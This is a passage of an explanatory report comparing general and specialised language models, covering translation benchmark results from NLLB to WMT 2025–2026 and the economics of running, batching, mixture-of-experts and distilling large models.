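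Meta, formerly Facebook, doubled the number of languages to 200 with NLLB-200, a mixture-of-experts model with 54.5 billion parameters. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* that the model's average BLEU score was 44 per cent higher than that of the best earlier systems. Those systems included M2M-100 and other multilingual models, so the figure measures progress among shared models and is weak evidence on whether they translate better than specialised ones.

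*No Language Left Behind* (2022), the original report on the model, gives a more useful comparison. For 11 languages with little data, it compares separate models with a dense shared model and a mixture of experts, using chrF++, a score based mainly on matching sequences of characters. When translating into English, the dense shared model beat the separate models for every language, by 4.4 to 12.5 points, and the mixture of experts added about a point more in most cases. Results for translating out of English varied widely. The dense model scored 18.8 points higher than the separate model for Akan, but 1.8 lower for Southern Pashto and 1.1 lower for Gujarati.

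NLLB-200 still benefited from specialisation after training. The researchers fine-tuned it separately for each language direction and type of text, using only 2,000 sentences each time. Its average score rose by 7.7 points for informal conversation, 5.8 for scripted speech, 4.1 for health and 3.1 for news. Without such tuning, NLLB-200 was not reliably better than M2M-100, an older model with half as many languages, when M2M-100 had been fine-tuned for news. It won in only 14 of 26 directions on a test of African news translation.

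Size also limits who can use such a model. *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022), a study of how to remove experts from the network, reports that the largest version takes 101.5 gigabytes of memory to store, so it needs at least four 32-gigabyte processors. The 3.3-billion-parameter dense version takes 6.2 gigabytes and fits on one. The largest version contains 1,536 experts, and languages of the same family tend to use similar ones. Someone who translates only between Zulu and English still has to store experts that mainly serve other languages, unless they can safely remove those experts.

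### The price of another language

Scaling laws for multilingual models are meant to predict how performance changes when a developer changes the model's size or adds a language. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports that, as a model grows, its loss on each language pair falls at a rate that doesn't depend on how much weight the pair has in training. A pair with a small share of the data may do worse at any given size, but it still improves as the model grows. This strengthens the incentive to build larger models, because a developer who pays for one increase in size improves the whole range of products.

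In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) studied general language models instead of dedicated translators. They trained more than 100 models on 23 languages from five families, and found that they could predict a model's loss on each family from that family's share of the training data, whatever the other languages were. If this holds widely, training on Spanish may help with Portuguese, but neither helps much with Japanese. The saving from putting unrelated families in one model would then come mainly from fewer training runs and simpler maintenance, rather than from transfer between families.

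In the ATLAS study, Longpre and colleagues also measured these relationships between individual languages, using a 38-by-38 table to record how much training on each language helps or harms each of the others. Their results don't necessarily conflict with those of He and colleagues, because measuring whole language families can hide help between close relatives. Longpre and colleagues also produced a formula for how much larger the model and its training data must become to make room for more languages, which a developer can use to estimate how much each added language raises F.

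### Who gains from sharing?

An average over a hundred languages gives Yoruba as much weight as French, but a translation company probably has far more customers for French. In Arivazhagan and colleagues' results, the 25 largest languages gained almost nothing in quality from sharing a model, even at 1.3 billion parameters. The incentive to share therefore depended on how many languages a firm wanted to offer. A firm that sold only German–English translation would have had little reason to adopt a model that was bigger than its own and hardly better. Google had a stronger reason because it had already chosen to offer over 100 languages, including many for which it could not train a good separate model however much it spent.

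Translation provides evidence of economies of scope, since one network could supply many language pairs for less than separate networks would cost. But it is a favourable case, because all the tasks turn a sentence in one language into a sentence with the same meaning in another, and in the strongest results the output is always English. The gains were smaller when the output languages differed, and He and colleagues' results suggest that they may be small between unrelated language families. These results do not show that a model would gain as much from learning translation alongside programming or medical diagnosis.

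These networks were all specialised models, and developers made some of them very large just to cover many languages well. General language models, which now also translate, can follow a wider range of instructions, such as to keep a letter formal or to summarise it first. The translation networks could not do this because they were trained to respond only to a token for the target language.

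## Do general language models now translate better than dedicated translation systems?

General language models are a harder test of whether general systems can beat specialised ones than Google's shared translation networks, because nobody built them mainly to translate. A firm that trains a model to write code and answer questions gets translation as a by-product. By 2025 the best general models beat all other systems in most of the language pairs that human judges compared. Small models adapted for translation came close in many of those pairs, and nearly all of these small models had started as general language models.

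### From GPT-3 to the WMT competition

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported BLEU scores for six translation directions. About 93 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically on matched sentence pairs. For the scores below, the researchers put 64 example translations before each sentence to be translated.

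| Direction | GPT-3 with examples | Best specialised system cited |
|---|---|---|
| French to English | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| German to English | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| Romanian to English | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| English to French | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| English to German | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| English to Romanian | 21.0 | 38.5 |

With example translations in its prompt, GPT-3 roughly matched dedicated systems when translating into English but scored 11 to 18 BLEU points lower when translating from English. OpenAI's researchers doubted that the French-to-English and German-to-English systems they cited were the best available. Without the examples, GPT-3's French-to-English score fell from 39.2 to 21.2.

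At WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (MT), teams translate the same unseen texts and human judges score the results. The organisers subtitled their 2023 report on large language models (LLMs) and translation "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet", and their 2024 report "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". In 2024, professional human translations were in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

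### The 2025 human ranking

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers added 20 language models, three anonymous online translation services and the 3.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's NLLB. The 2025 competition covered 30 language pairs, and human judges scored translations in 16 of them. The organisers chose difficult news articles, social media threads and video transcripts as test material, and added fiction and, for Czech, school exercises.

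For 14 language pairs, the judges marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. For English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, they classified each error and the organisers computed a penalty from the errors, so those scores are negative. The organisers then tested the differences between systems for statistical significance and grouped together systems that the tests could not distinguish. The table shows the number of language pairs for which each system was in the top group, excluding human translations.

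| System | Kind of model | Pairs in the top group, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | General | 4 |
| Algharb | Adapted from Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 3 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Adapted from Hunyuan, 7 billion | 3 |
| Wenyiil | Adapted from Qwen 3, 14 billion | 2 |
| GemTrans | Adapted from Gemma 3, 27 billion | 1 |
| Mistral Medium | General | 1 |

A general model was in the top group for every pair except English–Chinese, where Algharb was alone in the top group with 88.4 and Gemini scored 83.8. Adapted models were in the top group for six pairs. Gemini matched or beat the human translation in nine of its 14 pairs (the organisers say ten, but their English–Italian results include no human translation). Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had one, a lower share than in 2024, though the languages were different and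 the texts harder.

Several features of the contest affect how far these results can be relied on. The organisers gave every general model the same plain prompt, while many teams had their systems write several translations and keep the one that an automatic scorer rated highest. Gemini, however, ran in a reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It produced 16.4 million tokens for the main test, compared with 3.5 million for GPT-4.1, and cost $250.80 to run, compared with $31.70 for GPT-4.1 and $6.60 for DeepSeek-V3, an open general model. Kocmi and colleagues say it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed to Gemini's results. The contest also had room to judge only about 18 systems per language pair. The organisers chose these by automatic score, with eight places reserved for open models of at most 20 billion parameters.

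WMT25 could no longer really compare general language models with systems built only for translation, because only two of the teams' systems were translation networks trained from scratch. Both came from Charles University in Prague, had less than a billion parameters and did not reach the human evaluation. Most of the other entries were general models that a team had trained further or prompted carefully, so the competition in effect compared these with general models used without adaptation.

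### What does adaptation add?

Some models entered in both their original and adapted forms, which gives a cleaner comparison than the overall ranking. One was Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model from Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. Its adapted version was called CommandA-WMT.

| Language pair | Command A | CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | 86.4 | 88.7 |
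| Czech to German | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Czech | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Italian | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 74.0 | 34.6 |

Adaptation usually raised scores by about two points, and some of that may have come from choosing among several outputs rather than from the training. The drop in Egyptian Arabic was much larger than any of these gains. Algharb and Shy-hunyuan-MT each scored 3.2 on that pair, while GPT-4.1, with no adaptation, scored 77.0. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write standard Arabic when the task called for the Egyptian dialect, and this affected the adapted models most.

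Human evaluators scored both GemTrans and the general model it was adapted from, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, in five language pairs. GemTrans's results ranged from 2.4 points worse than Gemma 3's, into Czech, to 5.8 points better, into Estonian. Smaller models can gain more from adaptation, because a large general model already translates well. UvA-MT, adapted from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, scored 71.8 from English to Italian, compared with 53.6 for the unadapted model.

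### Tencent's 7-billion-parameter translator

The strongest evidence for small specialised models is Shy-hunyuan-MT, entered by the Chinese technology company Tencent. It was the best of the small open systems in ten of the 16 language pairs. Among all systems, it reached the top group in three pairs and came an untied second from English into both Russian and Czech. It scored higher than GPT-4.1 in six of the 15 pairs in which judges scored both. A buyer who needs only those languages could get similar quality from a model small enough to run on one ordinary graphics processor.

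Tencent's team started from Hunyuan-7B, a general language model, and fine-tuned it on several larger language models' translations of the same texts.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write a group of translations for each source text. An automatic scorer gives translation i a reward rᵢ, and the training program computes

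Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

The program adjusts the model's parameters to make a translation more likely if its Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each translation is compared with the model's other attempts at the same text, so the team did not need a human translation of every text.

The rewards came from XCOMET-XXL, a network trained to predict human ratings, and from DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters that was prompted to grade translations. The competition's automatic ranking combined a smaller version of XCOMET with grades from other general models prompted in the same way. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking in all but one of the language pairs that also had human scores. Human judges rated it less favourably. From English to Japanese, for example, it had the best automatic score,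 but the judges gave it 79.9 and placed it in a group that started at eighth place. Kocmi and colleagues think the training rewards may explain the difference. The organisers had already warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores could favour systems that use such scores to choose among their outputs.

Shy-hunyuan-MT is a win for specialisation at the point of use. The customer runs only 7 billion parameters, and Tencent gave up whatever other abilities the last two stages eroded. But its development depended on large general models, which supplied the example translations and part of the grading, and its base was a general model too. In the efficiency argument's terms, Tencent paid a small adaptation cost, aᵢ, because it and other firms had already paid F several times over. A team without access to those models would have had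 to buy far more human translation and grading. It is unknown how much worse its model would have been, because the competition included no version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without the larger models' help.

### The 2026 competition and newer models

WMT (2026) changed the task in ways that suit language models. Each text now comes with instructions, for example to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or preserve a web page's markup, and ignoring them counts as a translation error. The organisers also promised human scores for nearly every entry and dropped the preliminary automatic ranking. They recommended the previous year's Hunyuan model as a starting point for teams that want to build a small open system.

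*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that works without human translations, and gives its ranking of the 2026 entries. Large general systems such as GPT-5.5 ranked near the top, while small general models, including a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, ranked near the bottom. If this ranking is right, a general model has to be large to translate well. But a single language model produced the ranking, and there were no human scores to check it against.

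*In the Blind* (2026) provides some human evidence. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues wanted machine translations good enough to serve as reference answers, so they had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used an automatic scorer to choose a version of each. Two of the seven were translation models, an earlier one from Tencent and TranslateGemma, which Google released in January 2026. Google fine-tuned Gemma 3 partly on translations written by Gemini and then applied reinforcement learning, a method much like the one Tencent had used for its own model. Google reported that the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma translated better than the general 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on its automatic scorer, MetricX.

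Kanojia and colleagues also relied on MetricX to choose among translations. They selected TranslateGemma's version for 809 documents, more than any other model's, although GPT-5.5 had up to five attempts at each document and TranslateGemma only one. When human judges scored the selections, those from the leading general models matched the strongest systems in the competition, while those from other models scored as much as 17 points lower. The second group combines TranslateGemma with four other models, so the gap does not measure TranslateGemma alone. It does suggest that automatic scores overstate the quality of translation models trained to score well on them.

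That matters when reading Tencent's most recent results. *Hy-MT3* (2026), by the company's Hunyuan team, presents three translation models for 102 languages. The largest has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. The table gives average scores over four sets of translation tests, using two scoring methods. The first is Tencent's own, in which two language models look for errors. The second is an older method with a different language model as judge.

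| Model | Tencent's method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| **Translation models** | | |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion | 88.50 | 81.87 |
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion | 75.05 | 71.66 |
| **General models, without reasoning** | | |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.02 | 81.08 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 71.55 | 73.84 |
| **General models, with reasoning** | | |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 |
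| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 |

The 30-billion-parameter translation model scored about 17 points higher than a general model of similar size that also uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. It matched Qwen3.8-Max, which needed over 30 times as much computation. Specialisation therefore helps a great deal at a given size, but a general model can make up the difference by being much larger. When the large general models used reasoning, they scored higher than the translation model, by several points on Tencent's method and about a point on the older one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got the highest score in the table, but it was also one of Tencent's two judges and may well have scored its own style higher.

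The average also includes translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese, where Tencent's Hy-MT3 is unusually strong. Qwen3.8-Max was slightly ahead on the WMT26 texts alone, scoring 86.88 to Hy-MT3's 85.63. Its lead was wider on long Chinese and English texts that require specialist knowledge, at 92.30 to 88.93. The Hunyuan team suggest that larger models can store more of the facts about the world that such texts require.

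Translation models have meanwhile caught up on following instructions. In Tencent's test of requests about style, glossaries and layout, Hy-MT3 scored 86.66 overall, Qwen3.8-Max 86.49 and Claude Opus 5.5 82.82, though Hy-MT3 was weaker when a request combined several constraints. Human judges also slightly preferred Hy-MT3 for translating video games. It got technical terms wrong in 0.08 per cent of samples, compared with 0.54 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tencent had trained it on game texts and designed the game test with the team behind its game *Honor of Kings*.

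### Languages with little data

Shared translation networks helped mainly by transferring what they learned from larger languages to smaller ones. General models are trained on even more text, so they might be expected to extend this benefit, and in WMT25 they did so for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. Gemini scored 94.9, compared with 92.6 for the human translation and 91.1 for Algharb, an adapted model. The quality of a small specialised model can drop sharply outside the languages its developer prepared it for, as with Shy-hunyuan-MT, which scored 1.7.

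Not all large general models were good at Bhojpuri, however. NLLB, Meta's translation network from 2022, was deliberately built to cover the language and has 3.3 billion parameters. It scored 75.6, statistically level with two general models more than a hundred times its size, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. NLLB scored only 24.1 in Icelandic. The human translation scored 87.5 in that language, nearly ten points more than Gemini, and most other systems were far behind both.

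No system produced usable Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Gemini came first with 9.8 out of 100, and many systems wrote Swahili instead. The human translation scored only 9.6 and the four judges hardly agreed, so the Maasai scores may reflect problems with the test more than the quality of the models.

Automatic scoring is least reliable for these languages. When Kanojia and colleagues first selected translations by automatic score alone, 54 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh came out in another language, nearly always Russian. The scorers gave high scores to fluent text regardless of its language. The researchers had to add a penalty for the wrong language before they could use the results.

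A specialised model can cover small languages if its developer pays to add them. Tencent's previous 30-billion-parameter model handled 38 languages, and on 64 others it scored 63.89 when translating to and from Chinese. After Tencent added those languages to Hy-MT3, the score rose to 91.52, about the same as Qwen3.8-Max. The 1.8-billion-parameter version improved even more, from 24.44 to 73.48, but stayed well below the larger one, as expected from the earlier work on interference. These scores come from language-model judges, which have been little tested in these languages.

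### What do commercial services run?

Companies that sell translation have been moving to language models, though often to ones tuned for the job. DeepL, a German translation company, introduced a language model specialised for translation in July 2024. In the company's own test, language experts preferred its output 1.3 times as often as Google Translate's and 1.7 times as often as ChatGPT's with GPT-4, but the models it was compared with have since been replaced. In December 2025 Google said it was bringing Gemini's abilities to text translation in Google Translate, at first between English and nearly 20 languages, to handle idioms and slang better. Around the same time, the Translate app began to offer some users a choice between a fast mode and an advanced one. People translating a menu or a street sign may care more about speed than nuance.

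Independent comparisons of dedicated translation services are scarce, partly because WMT hides their names. Dranch (2025) writes in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that large language models beat Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex on every task. The results in the WMT25 report, which he co-wrote, are less one-sided. The anonymous service ONLINE-B scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 4 from English into Estonian (60.2 to 53.0), Icelandic (51.8 to 47.8) and Serbian (90.6 to 90.0), but it never reached the top group and scored only 1.7 in Egyptian Arabic. The Russian company Yandex entered a translation model built on its own general model, YandexGPT. This model scored 72.0 from English into Russian, the language of its home market, while Gemini scored 83.4.

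In the tests for Hy-MT3, Microsoft Translator averaged 71.09, well below the leading general models and slightly below Tencent's own 1.8-billion-parameter model. The difference was much smaller for translation between English and 31 fairly widely used languages, where Microsoft scored 89.12 and the largest Hy-MT3 model scored 94.82. Someone translating product descriptions from English into Spanish might not notice the difference.

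Firms that release new translation models now often already own a general model. Google, Tencent and Cohere all do, and Cohere presents its translation model as a way to save money. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that Cohere graded the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because older automatic scorers no longer agree well with human judges. Even the WMT contest for small, fast translators starts from a general model. In its main track, every team has to shrink the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, 2026).

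## Does a large model cost more to run?

The efficiency argument concerns only the cost of building models. Size tends to raise the cost of running them. A dense model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times as much computation for each token. The difference in cost is often smaller, and the large model can even cost less per token, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token and a small model with few customers leaves hardware idle.

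### Two operations per parameter

To read or write a token, a dense network uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token, which is 350 billion for GPT-3. Training takes more because, after each forward pass, the training program works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust its parameters. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that this backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, because the program must compute the effects of changing both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes about 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

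The rule, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI paper by Kaplan and colleagues, leaves out some of the work. For each new token, the network also refers back to the earlier text, which takes longer as the text grows. In a network as wide as GPT-3, this extra work would equal the 2N operations at about 150,000 tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* adds a term for the part of the network that handles the vocabulary. Both corrections shrink relative to 2N as a model grows, so the rule understates the work by a slightly larger proportion for small models than for large ones.

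If customers use V tokens over the model's lifetime, running it takes 2NV operations. This equals the training computation when

2NV = 6ND, or V = 3D.

Training and running costs both rise in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model of any size costs more to run than it did to train once it has served about three tokens for every token of training. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, so running costs would overtake training costs after 45 trillion. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day would reach that point in 45 days. A firm with a million requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would need more than 120 years.

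### Smaller models, trained for longer

A developer who expects heavy use can save money by making the model smaller and training it on more data, since many combinations of model size and data give the same loss under Hoffmann's formula. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the formula, describes Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained with the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher and, with a quarter of the parameters, needed about a quarter of the arithmetic for each token.

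*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) fixes the loss, where Hoffmann fixed the training budget, and minimises the total computation for training (6ND) and serving (2NV). A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens should train a 7-billion-parameter model on more data, which saves 17 per cent of the computation. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens served, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28 per cent.

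These savings depend on the developer forecasting demand before training starts, and the formula may exaggerate them. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that the models kept improving, but more slowly than the formula predicts when fitted to ordinary training runs. The recommended models are about half the usual size, so running costs are a reason to trim a general model but don't by themselves justify replacing it with a tiny model that does a single job.

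### Reading the parameters once for many customers

Arithmetic is only part of the cost of running a model. To generate each token, the chip must first fetch the model's parameters from memory. If several customers are waiting, it can fetch each parameter once and use it to generate a token for each of them, which engineers call batching.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper for the research institute Epoch AI, sets out the mechanics. Suppose each parameter takes up w bytes, the chip reads M bytes and does C operations per second, and b requests share a batch. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so in the simplest case the time to produce one token for every request is the longer of the two:

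time per step = max(wN/M, 2Nb/C).

The cost per token is this time divided by b. As more requests join the batch, the cost falls until reading and arithmetic take equally long, at b = wC/2M. Beyond that point, larger batches make customers wait longer without lowering the cost.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory read that much in about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so a chip serving a single customer spends nearly all its time reading. If it serves about 300 customers at once, it is fully busy, and at a rent of $2 an hour the cost of a million tokens falls from about $2.70 to about one cent.

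Real services get only part of this saving. Chips spend time exchanging results, and customers who want fast answers force the provider to use smaller batches. Erdil estimates that a typical arrangement for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 uses about 17 per cent of the chips' arithmetic capacity. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites measurements on medical models in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. Perfect sharing would have cut it by a factor of six. The cost falls most steeply at loads below 8 requests.

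Low utilisation also means that running costs overtake training costs sooner, if both are measured in money rather than operations. Sardana and colleagues assume that hardware works at 50 per cent of its capacity in training and at 1 per cent when writing output. On that assumption, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model that serves 2 trillion tokens costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest model of equal quality, though it needs only 1.3 per cent more operations than the model that minimises them. The 1 per cent figure describes small batches and is too low for a busy provider. Erdil puts utilisation when writing at a third to a fifth of its level when reading a prompt, which is usually close to the level in training. The cost of writing output would then overtake the cost of training at between 0.6 and 1 token served per token of training, instead of 3.

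Batching does not reduce the cost of rereading stored intermediate results. The chip stores these results for each customer's text, rereads them for every new token, and cannot use one customer's results for another. Erdil calculates that with 100,000 tokens of text per request, this rereading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has over five times as many parameters but stores about a sixth as much per token of text, and Erdil estimates that it costs roughly a sixth as much to run on such long texts when speed is unimportant. The parameter count can therefore be a poor guide to cost for a firm that analyses long contracts.

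### Idle machines and pooled demand

The number of requests that fills a chip, wC/2M, does not depend on the model's size, but a small model processes requests much faster, so it needs far more traffic to keep a chip busy. At the H100's advertised speed, one chip could produce 5.4 billion tokens a day with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The firm with a million requests a day would use less than a fifth of that capacity, even if the requests arrived evenly around the clock.

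Suppose that at full load a small specialised model costs 1 unit per token and a large general one costs 10. The provider pays for the machine whether or not it is working, so the actual cost per token is the full-load cost divided by utilisation. If the small model runs at 5 per cent utilisation and the large one at 60 per cent, their costs are

1/0.05 = 20 and 10/0.60 = 16.7.

The large model is cheaper here, even though it does ten times as much computation per token. The small model becomes cheaper once its utilisation passes 1/16.7, or 6 per cent, so the large model has the advantage only when the specialised one is idle nearly all the time.

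A general model can reach higher utilisation because it pools demand from many jobs. Suppose each job averages m requests per second with a standard deviation of s, and the provider buys enough capacity to cover the average plus two standard deviations. If n jobs vary independently, their total demand averages nm but its standard deviation is only s√n, because peaks in some jobs coincide with lulls in others. Utilisation is then

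m/(m + 2s/√n).

With m = 10 and s = 20, a single job uses 20 per cent of its capacity, and a hundred pooled jobs use 71 per cent. Pooling gains less if demand from the jobs rises and falls together, as it will if all the customers work office hours in one time zone.

Small models can share hardware too. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for four 8-billion-parameter models and can switch between them as requests arrive. This reduces idle time, but requests for different models can't share a batch because they need different parameters. Adapters largely solve that problem. The developer leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, for each job. Fifty adapted versions can then run from one copy of the model, and one batch can contain requests for all of them.

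Pooling therefore favours general models, or at least a shared base, over separate ones, but it does not favour large models over small ones. A small general model with the same mixed traffic and the same 60 per cent utilisation as the large one costs 1.7 units per token instead of 16.7. The large model is worth the extra cost only if it does work that the small one can't do well enough.

### Large models that use few of their parameters

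A mixture of experts, the design of Google's 600-billion-parameter translation network, weakens the link between size and running cost. The arithmetic depends only on the active parameters, those that a token actually passes through. If a model activates one in s of its experts, then

active parameters = shared parameters + expert parameters/s,

and each token takes about twice that many operations. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only about 37 billion for each token.

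The saving on memory is much smaller, because different tokens in a batch need different experts. If the gate chooses experts evenly and independently, the share of them that a batch of b requests will use is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b.

If each request uses one in 32 experts, a batch of 32 requests uses 64 per cent of them and a batch of 100 uses 96 per cent. The chips must then read nearly the whole model, even though each request uses little of it. To read as little per request as a dense model with the same number of active parameters, the provider needs a batch larger by the ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 18 for DeepSeek-V3. A mixture of experts is therefore most economical for a provider with heavy traffic.

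Erdil's cost model gives the following figures for three AI models at one byte per parameter, running on H100 chips at $2 an hour. It assumes that customers will pay considerably more for faster answers.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second for each customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | $0.27 | 107 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | $1.31 | 61 |
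| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | $1.10 | 116 |

DeepSeek-V3 is larger than the dense 405-billion-parameter model but cheaper and faster to run. It costs four times as much to run as the 70-billion-parameter model, even though it does about half the arithmetic per token. The number of active parameters alone can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of a model's running cost. These figures are calculated costs of serving short texts at speed, not market prices.

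A small model can also help to run a large one. In speculative decoding, the small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so the chips read the large model's parameters once for several tokens rather than once per token. The rule for accepting or rejecting each drafted token ensures that the final text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil calculates that if 80 per cent of the drafted tokens are accepted, the 405-billion-parameter Llama, at two bytes per parameter, speeds up from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while its cost rises from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

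Even with such methods, larger models tend to be slower. Erdil finds that the top speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its size, so a model 100 times larger generates text about ten times more slowly. This closely fits Google's measurements of its PaLM models, which needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A phone assistant or a robot may therefore need a small model, however cheap the large one becomes.

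### The SoerenMind and Gwern exchange

*Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer using the name SoerenMind, argued that running costs would hold large models back. GPT-3 cost 6 cents for 750 words, so by the post's reasoning a model 1,000 times larger would cost $60 for the same text, about as much as a good human writer. SoerenMind also pointed out that running billions of copies would require many new supercomputers, in reply to people who assumed that a developer could run almost unlimited copies cheaply once it had paid for training. A later edit softened the claim to say that running costs might turn out to be a bottleneck.

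Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that the surest way to get a cheap, fast, small model was to build "an expensive slow big model" first. GPT-3 customers already developed their prompts on the largest version, then moved to the smallest one that could follow them. Developers could also distil a large model into a smaller one, remove some of its parameters, or use it to write training examples for smaller models. OpenAI's researchers had recently used the largest GPT-3 to teach smaller versions to translate.

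SoerenMind and Gwern disagreed about how much of a large model's ability would survive distillation. SoerenMind cited Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, which lost most of its advantage when engineers distilled it into a dense model a fifth of its size. Gwern replied that the engineers could discard 99 per cent of the parameters and still keep about a third of the gain over an ordinary small model. SoerenMind also thought mixtures of experts mainly made training cheaper, while Gwern thought they mainly made models cheaper to run for services such as Google Translate.

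Other commenters questioned the $60. One said that hardware capable of 100 trillion operations per second rented for well under a dollar an hour. By the 2N rule, GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion operations to write 750 words, or roughly 1,000 tokens. At a dollar an hour and full utilisation, this would cost about a tenth of a cent, and OpenAI was charging about 60 times that. The same computation on a model 1,000 times larger would have cost about $1 rather than $60, though real utilisation would have been far below 100 per cent, making the actual cost higher.

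SoerenMind was right that running costs would become a major constraint. In 2025 Erdil wrote that they had come to match or in some cases exceed the cost of training. Developers responded much as the argument implied they should, and nobody has announced a dense model anywhere near 1,000 times the size of GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, notes that the leading companies' models had become smaller and cheaper since 2023, while revenue from running them had at least tripled each year. SoerenMind had also warned that longer texts and more complex ways of generating answers could push costs up, as happened with reasoning models.

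Gwern was right about the remedy. Small models trained with the help of larger ones are now ordinary products, including Tencent's and Google's translation models, and a mixture of experts is a common design for large models. Gwern and SoerenMind were each partly right about the purpose of that design. It cuts the arithmetic in training and in use by the same factor, so running costs still overtake training costs once the model has served about three tokens for every token it was trained on, as SoerenMind's remarks implied. But the running cost per token is lower than for a dense model of the same total size, as Gwern said.

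### When does distillation pay?

The 2N and 6N rules give a rough answer. Suppose a developer already has a model with 70 billion parameters and wants to distil it into one with 7 billion. For each token of distillation, the large model does 140 billion operations to produce its prediction and the small one does 42 billion to learn from it, or 182 billion in all. Afterwards, each token that the small model handles in place of the large one saves 140 − 14 = 126 billion operations. The developer recovers the computation after

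182/126 ≈ 1.4

tokens served per token of distillation. If distillation takes 100 billion tokens, the firm with a billion tokens of traffic a day breaks even in about five months. A large provider would do so within hours.

The calculation assumes that the small model is good enough for the customers it takes over, and it leaves out the cost of training the large one. That cost is easier to bear if it is spread across many small models. High running costs also limit which models a firm serves more than which ones it trains. A developer may therefore have good reason to train a very large model that few customers use directly, and to sell smaller models derived from it.

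But the firm that pays for the large model may not get all of the benefit. Tencent trained its translator partly using outputs and grades from other firms' models. If rivals can do this cheaply, each developer has more reason to wait for someone else to pay for the expensive model.

### Paying for more tokens

For reasoning models, the cost of a finished task matters more than the cost of a token, because each token of their intermediate steps costs as much to produce as a token of the answer. By the 2N rule, a model that writes ten times as many tokens as a dense model ten times its size needs the same amount of arithmetic.

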